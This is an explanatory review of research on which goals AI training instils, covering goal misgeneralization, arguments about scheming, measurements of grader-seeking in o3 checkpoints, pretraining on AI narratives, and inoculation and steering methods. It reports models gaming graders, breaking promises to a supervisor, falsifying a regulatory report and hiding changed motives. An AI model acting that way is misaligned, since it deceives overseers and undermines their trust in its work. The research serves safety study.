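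When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Even the original agent took some account of the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

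It is also hard to say exactly what the agent had learned. The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

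Two maze games showed other reasons why an agent might adopt the wrong goal. In one, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which fits the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers. In the other, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent then went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

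### From coins to more capable models

The case for concern about more capable systems rests on four premises:

1. Behaviour that earns high reward in training fits several goals.
2. The training data do not choose between these goals, so the learner's inductive bias does.
3. The goal it favours may differ from the intended one.
4. The difference may show only outside training.

CoinRun supports all four, but its training levels were deliberately ambiguous. Ordinary training data may contain counterexamples, and a developer who suspects a competing goal can add more.

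This remedy doesn't work well against reward-seeking. Developers of language models often use an automatic grader, such as a set of unit tests, to score a model's answers, and the model may learn to seek high scores from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A training example that penalised it would have to reward an answer that the grader scores low, which is impossible when the grader determines the reward. When the grader is right, a reward-seeking model earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, and it earns more when the grader is wrong.

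Many of the experiments in earlier sections support the premise about inductive bias, but stages other than pretraining can also change which goal a model learns. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained its cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements about which cheeses the model likes. The first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

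Experiments show that a model can learn an unintended goal and that this can go unnoticed during training. They do not show how often it happens in capable models.

Some researchers fear a worse outcome, in which a model hides its goal on purpose. To do this, the model would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and conclude that behaving well now will help it later. The CoinRun agent provides no evidence of any of this, so the case for deliberate deception has relied more on theoretical arguments about which goals training favours.

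### Counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines arguments that training could produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later. According to the counting argument, only a few goals would make a model behave well for other reasons, such as wanting what its developers want or wanting high reward, while almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to behave well until it has more freedom. If far more of the goals that fit training lead to scheming, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Evan Hubinger has made similar arguments.

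Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. For example, 2^64 functions fit the training data of Mingard and colleagues' seven-input networks, and only one of them is right on all the other inputs. Counting functions would suggest the network has almost no chance of doing better than guessing, yet the strongly biased networks generalised well to simple targets. Counting fails here because it gives every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch average does.

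Hubinger answered that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. However, it also means that the number of goals that lead to scheming doesn't settle the question. Suppose there are 1,000 such goals and each takes k more bits to specify than the intended goal. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, their combined weight relative to the intended goal is

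1,000 × 2^(−k).

This is about 31 if k is 5 and about 0.03 if k is 15. The conclusion depends on k, which nobody has measured for the goals of a large language model.

Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument, that scheming is worth taking seriously because many different goals could lead to it and so little is known about how training selects goals. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't establish a particular probability of scheming.

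Counting the weight settings that produce each goal applies to a network that starts from random weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from one pretrained setting, so the goal it learns depends on which goals training can easily reach from there. Most conceivable long-term goals may be irrelevant because the pretrained model has almost no tendency to pursue them. This doesn't rule out scheming, since pretraining text contains many stories about deceptive characters, including AIs.

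### Simplicity and speed arguments

Hubinger argues that a bias towards simple solutions would favour schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal. It can work out how to behave in training from its general understanding of the world, so training doesn't have to build a detailed account of human values into the goal itself.

A simplicity bias can affect which goal an agent learns first, as one small agent shows. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent moved around a grid to find cheese, which was in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it went reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Its local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Munn and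 Wei also used, rose as its performance improved. The agent therefore learned a simple but wrong goal first and replaced it with a more complex one. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the last change would not have improved its performance.

This agent had no pretraining, but a pretrained model may already represent human values and many other possible goals. Training then only needs to point to one of these concepts. A model with a million concepts would need about 20 bits to identify one, however complicated the concept is. If all the pointers were equally long, simplicity would favour no goal over another. Common concepts might have shorter pointers, and a difference of 10 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. For a pretrained model, the simplicity argument therefore depends on which concepts pretraining has made easiest to use as goals. Carlsmith also considered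 the idea of pointers, and doubted that simpler goals give schemers a large advantage.

Training that favours quick answers, however, should disfavour schemers, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal, while a model whose goal is to behave well can skip this step. How much this matters depends on how much computation the extra reasoning takes, and pretraining may already have made such reasoning easy. Many recent models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a few more sentences may make little difference. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Reward-seeking isn't the same as scheming, but it also requires thinking about how training works, and training had not eliminated such thinking.

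Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of a network, as if training selects its content from a list of options. The CoinRun agent gives their objection some support, because its actor and critic learned to favour different things. Arguments about which goal is simplest or fastest are harder to apply to a model whose parts do not share a single goal.

### Siding with the grader

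Reward-seeking is easier to test than scheming because a researcher can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one experiment, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed.

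The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume that users shared it and then change its style to please them. With f as one of the two styles and R as the rate at which the model uses it, the score is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users do not) − logit R(users prefer f, grader does not),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

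Højmark and colleagues checked this method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader over users on three of the four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, which had been less successful than that of the other two. They also tested models Redwood Research had trained with rewards that encouraged cheating on coding tasks. On one choice of style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

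The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that improved o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, rose from the early to the late checkpoints in all three comparisons. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but the evidence from the other two was mixed. Gaps between the other authorities changed little.

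Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise would help it finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column applies the formula above to these rates.

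| Checkpoint | Documents say grader rewards completion | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly to beliefs about the grader in a second test, in which it could complete its task only by falsifying a regulatory report.

The invented documents turn an ambiguous situation into a disambiguating test, in the sense used for the red circles and blue squares. The results suggest that reinforcement learning moved this model towards seeking the grader's approval and away from following its developers' wishes. Another explanation could be that later checkpoints had learned more from the documents, but then the gaps between other authorities should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none that accounted for the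 trend.

The evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints hadn't had the safety training that normally comes before release. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect another goal, so it can't show whether a model is a schemer.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that each possible response has a fixed trait score s and that a training step multiplies its probability by w. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of w is 1, and the equation reduces to

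change in average trait = Cov(w, s).

Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are bad, and a training step multiplies the probability of each good response by 1.2 and each bad one by 0.8. If 60% of the good responses and 40% of the bad ones are flattering, the overall rate of flattery rises from 50% to 52%, even though the reward doesn't depend on flattery. In the simplest experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the model chose from a fixed list of responses and the reward function stayed the same. Traits became more common if they were positively correlated with reward and rarer if they were negatively correlated with it.

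Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model trains equally often in N environments and can succeed in each of them in two ways. It can use a local trick that works only there, or it can work out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the logit that determines how often the model uses a successful strategy grows at the rate

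share of training where it applies × probability of using it × (1 − average reward).

The local trick applies in 1/N of training, while reward-seeking applies in all of it. Reward-seeking therefore grows faster if

N × p(reward-seeking) > p(local trick).

If the model starts by using the local trick 10% of the time and reward-seeking 0.1% of the time, reward-seeking needs more than 100 environments to grow faster than the tricks and become the dominant strategy. An early lead grows because the model practises a strategy more often as it becomes more probable. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning.

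The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relationship. When reward-seeking starts out less probable, it needs more varied training to dominate. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary is close to a straight line, and the condition above also gives a straight line. However, the calculation assumes that practice at reward-seeking carries over completely to every environment, while practice at a local trick carries over to none. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

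Doing what the user wants also works in many environments, and a pretrained chat model is probably more inclined to do that than to seek reward when training starts. Varied training could therefore favour the intended goal over local tricks. Whether reward-seeking overtakes the intended goal would depend on how likely each was at the start and how often graders reward the wrong behaviour. Varying the coin's position solved the problem in CoinRun because it penalised the wrong goal, but adding more environments with the same kind of grading error would reward the wrong goal.

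Motives other than reward-seeking could produce much the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward only for its current task, so a model with a longer-term aim might behave differently once that task is over.

How far such a strategy spreads also depends on which situations the model treats as similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to hack and cheat on graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape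 onto the internet. Its bad behaviour therefore spread less widely than in emergent misalignment. But it could be led to do either when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, so safety tests without a visible grader would have missed this.

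## How a model's preferences can be changed

When several rules fit the training data, developers can change which one a model learns by changing its preference beforehand or by adding data that fit only one of the rules. A changed preference should affect what the model learns from every later dataset that leaves the same choice open. Added data only provide evidence against a particular rule, and the model may move to another unwanted rule that also fits. Anguita and colleagues changed the preference by rescaling a network's initial weights, and Yang and Park by copying another model's representation. Other methods act at stages from before pretraining to the middle of fine-tuning.

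### Formal languages before English

A formal language is a set of strings that satisfy an exact rule, such as "every opening bracket has a matching closing one". In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such strings before training them on English, a stage they called pre-pretraining. Matching brackets requires a model to keep track of symbols that belong together across a distance, and so does grammar. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) had used the method earlier, in *Injecting structural hints*, to study which structures help a model learn English, Japanese and Basque.

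Hu and colleagues compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | one type of bracket, nested |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | several types, nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | several types, which may cross |
| ww | 123123 | a string followed by its copy |

They expected the best results from languages that have hierarchical structure and that a transformer can learn well enough to handle longer strings than it trained on. By their analysis, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions. They then trained models with 160 million weights on English for 10,000 steps. Models that had first trained for 500 steps on k-Shuffle Dyck predicted English best. Those that had started with k-Dyck came second, although it meets only the first condition, so the theory doesn't fully explain the ranking. The copying language didn't improve prediction, and random strings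 made it worse.

Training on any of the four formal languages made the models better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones, while 500 extra steps of training on English did not. A larger model, with a billion weights, needed 33% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as an ordinary one. Some of the effect persisted after the switch to English, because attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) that the model developed for brackets remained important for its grammar.

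However, too much formal training was harmful. The larger model also saw only about 1.6 billion tokens of English, and nobody knows whether the advantage would last through a pretraining run hundreds of times longer. Hu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models on ambiguous data, so their results show that the models learned grammar from less text but don't directly show whether they prefer a grammatical rule to a surface rule when both fit the data.

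### Distilling a prior into the initial weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network one particular preference that they had written down in advance. They did this in three steps:

1. They defined a Bayesian prior over formal languages that favours those with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB".
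2. They sampled many languages from this prior, and strings from each language.
3. They used the samples for meta-learning, which is training that makes later learning easier. In each round, a copy of the network trained on one language and took a test on new strings from it. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would do better after the same training.

The procedure looks for initial weights θ that minimise

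E_L [ test loss on L after training on L from θ ],

where E_L is the average over languages L from the prior. McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that it had not seen. It learned them from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program that used such a prior explicitly, while the same kind of network with ordinary initial weights needed about ten times as many. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which would have taken the Bayesian program too long. The method worked less well for transformers than for the recurrent network they used.

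*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network does not have a Bayesian prior. A prior would count against complicated rules throughout training, whereas meta-learning only sets where training starts. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each small dataset for 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, its error on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with many possible strings.

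They also tested it on the language in which each string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. A learner that had found the rule could predict where a string should end for any number of As, but the network could do so only up to 38, and a hundred times as much data raised this limit only to 45.

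A favourable starting point is still an inductive bias, but the experiment shows how easily such a bias can be lost. Ordinary pretraining also influences fine-tuning by setting its starting point, so a long fine-tuning run could likewise weaken the preferences a model gained in pretraining.

### What pretraining text tells a model about AI

Pretraining text contains many factual and fictional descriptions of AI systems, and a model acting as an AI assistant may draw on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

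The models then chose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's. About two-thirds of the scenarios resembled situations described in the synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
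|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a larger effect than removing bad ones. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

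This is good evidence of a changed preference, since the fine-tuning data were the same for all the models. The fine-tuning was a mild test of durability, though, because its safety examples were mostly about misuse by users and had little to do with the scenarios. The model pretrained on badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, so a pretrained model's tendencies don't always carry over in a simple way. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

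The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The earlier Bayesian example with invented characters suggests a possible reason. In that example, each piece of bad car advice multiplied the odds of a malicious character by 50. If better pretraining text made every malicious character 100 times rarer, two extra pieces of bad advice would more than cancel the improvement. The generally malicious character would still be 100 times as likely as the one that is malicious only about cars, and pretraining would have to change that ratio to prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that synthetic documents added after pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment in models that learned to cheat for reward.

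### How few contrary examples are enough

Adding disambiguating examples to the fine-tuning data is the most direct way to change what a model learns. In the Bayesian calculation used earlier, the number needed to reverse a preference is

n > ln(prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio),

where the likelihood ratio is how much better the other rule predicts each example. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the other rule by a factor of 2, ten examples are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

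Warstadt and colleagues needed between 10 and 100 examples in 10,000 to reverse most preferences for surface features. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a similarly small share can undo a preference that developers want to keep. They studied alignment midtraining, in which developers train a pretrained model on documents about how it should behave, then fine-tune it. Chloe Li and colleagues also used this method in their experiment with cheese preferences.

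In one experiment, researchers had models assign crews to trading voyages. A model could pursue profit by choosing the cheapest crew, or it could follow an invented charter that allocates work by fixed rules and ignores cost. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the motives led to different choices, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

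Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. The charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

The training method mattered even without contrary examples. In a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on an equally ambiguous task. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason first, it often recalled parts of the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

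The effect of midtraining also spread only weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air obeyed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter documents. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. In this experiment, a small amount of direct evidence outweighed a large amount of text intended to shape the preference, but most of these comparisons rest on a single run in one invented world, and AI companies may have better methods.

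### When clean data make a behaviour conditional

Developers could also try to dilute bad examples with good ones, or train on good ones afterwards. Wang and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by training briefly on correct answers, but they tested the result mainly with general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked such questions both plainly and in a format that resembled the bad training data.

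Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for each answer as Python text, 25% of that model's answers were misaligned, as were 22% of the answers from a model whose data contained only 20% insecure code. The helpful conversations had taught them to behave well in conversation, but the models could still behave badly when the context looked like programming.

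Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 of them, the misalignment rate was close to zero on plain questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. Later training can therefore remove most of a conditional behaviour, but only a test that includes the right cue can confirm this.

*Homeopathic Learning* describes a case in which clean training examples cause odd behaviour to appear. Training on a set of odd examples alone may have almost no effect. If the data also contain clean examples of the same kind of task, the model may show the odd behaviour elsewhere, whenever the input contains a cue that accompanied only the odd examples. The effect occurred in two small language models and an image classifier.

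*Homeopathic Learning* explains this with a regression model, and the earlier example of a frozen representation gives the same result. Suppose the model represents the kind of task with strength 3 and the cue with strength 1. Every odd example has both and should get an output of 1, so the output layer ends with weights of (0.3, 0.1), as it did for colour and shape. A new question that contains the cue but belongs to a different task gets an output of only 0.1, so the behaviour hardly shows. The clean examples have the task without the cue and should get an output of 0, which forces the task's weight to 0. The weights must then be (0, 1), so the same question gets an output of 1.

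The clean examples were evidence against the rule "do this in tasks of this kind", so only the rule based on the cue still fitted. This explanation is simplified and ignores the choice of optimiser, which also affected the results. But it implies that developers can't judge whether a group of examples is harmless without considering the rest of the training set.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

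Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. Developers add an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later used normal capitalisation, though still often in Spanish.

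Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. For a choice between two outcomes, gradient descent pushes up the logit of the correct one in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.99, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.01, while the push towards capitals is unaffected.

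The method also works for broader traits. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without that prompt, the models were far less misaligned than ordinary fine-tuned ones, though those trained on insecure code still wrote it. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment.

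A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the method to a competing feature. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores in the training data but tended to have low scores in the test data. Telling the model during training that such reviews score higher recovered most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost by relying on this shortcut. The method also reduced cheating on coding tests, excessive agreement with users, and abusive replies.

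In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that more strongly produced the behaviour in the original model tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the original model cheat, yet some still protected it well, so surprise does not fully explain the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt says.

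Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to misbehave often fail to produce the behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses them.

Inoculation adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Every training answer still shows the behaviour, so the data provide no evidence against it, but the answers now also fit the rule "do this when asked". The model's existing habit of following instructions favours that rule. Without the instruction, the model's behaviour then depends mainly on what it did before training. A prompt can still bring the unwanted behaviour back.

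Dubiński and colleagues showed this with a dataset that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's identity when questions have a certain format. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation gave his 31% of the time. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the prompt was used again. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered the identity. Training models on answers they had written themselves reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

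*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why opposite instructions can trigger the same behaviour. Prompts brought an inoculated behaviour back more strongly when they produced activations closer to those the model had in training. Similarity in activations predicted how strongly the behaviour returned better than similarity in wording or meaning did. How the model represents a prompt therefore seems to determine whether it responds as it would in the training situation, although the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

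Contrasting examples can narrow the situations in which a model shows a trained behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combines an inoculation instruction, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, with clean examples under other prompts, including some that negate the instruction. Leaving out the negated prompts made the unwanted behaviour appear in more situations. Developers can therefore make an unwanted behaviour conditional on a prompt they never intend to use.

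Inoculation could matter most in reinforcement learning, where models find ways to cheat by themselves. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in almost every training task when a sentence in the prompt pointed to it, and almost never once researchers removed that sentence. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites another study in which the protection was only partial. It also notes that Anthropic has described using the technique to train Claude models. How long the protection lasts is uncertain. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, it weakened in two of the four settings as training continued, possibly because the model stopped treating the instruction as an instruction.

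*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to move inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but the method had the same weakness. It used a new word to mark a "quarantined" context for unsafe behaviour. Mentioning that word in a later prompt raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and ordinary words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it.

### Changing the activations during fine-tuning

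Developers can also intervene in the representation while the model trains. Tan and colleagues cite a method by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, concept ablation, which removes an unwanted concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the activations h become

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

In the earlier example, a red circle had the representation (3, 1), with colour first and shape second. Removing the colour direction leaves (0, 1). The colour weight then receives no gradient, so the new output layer learns only from shape and ends with weights of (0, 1). Even after restoring the colour direction at the end of training, the model labels a blue circle by its shape, although the training set contained no blue circles.

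Ablating the colour direction changes the model's preference without adding evidence, because the data stay ambiguous. During training, the ablation acts like what Wilson calls a restriction bias, since it excludes every rule that uses that direction. The example assumes a frozen representation that stores colour in a single known direction. If the whole network is fine-tuned, it might rebuild the concept from other activations. Later training without the ablation could bring the colour rule back if the new data favoured it.

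Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed adding a direction instead of removing one. In preventative steering, developers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. If the training answers require 5 units of sycophancy and the vector supplies 4, the weights have to supply only 1, which is all that remains when the vector is removed. The logic is the same as in inoculation, but preventative steering doesn't depend on whether the model obeys a prompt.

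Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three open models, using training data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait's rate from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy still appeared in 28–76% of answers and hallucination in 70–95%. The models' general knowledge and the coherence of their answers hardly changed.

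Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on something else, the models' refusal of harmful requests:

| Model | Hallucination with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers apparently weakened refusal, and steering had the welcome side effect of largely preventing this. With sycophancy, the changes were small and went in different directions, and in Llama the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The larger differences show that a vector extracted for one trait can affect others, which a developer would miss by measuring only the target trait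 and general ability. The researchers did not train the steered models further, so it is unknown whether a trait suppressed by steering would stay suppressed after more fine-tuning.
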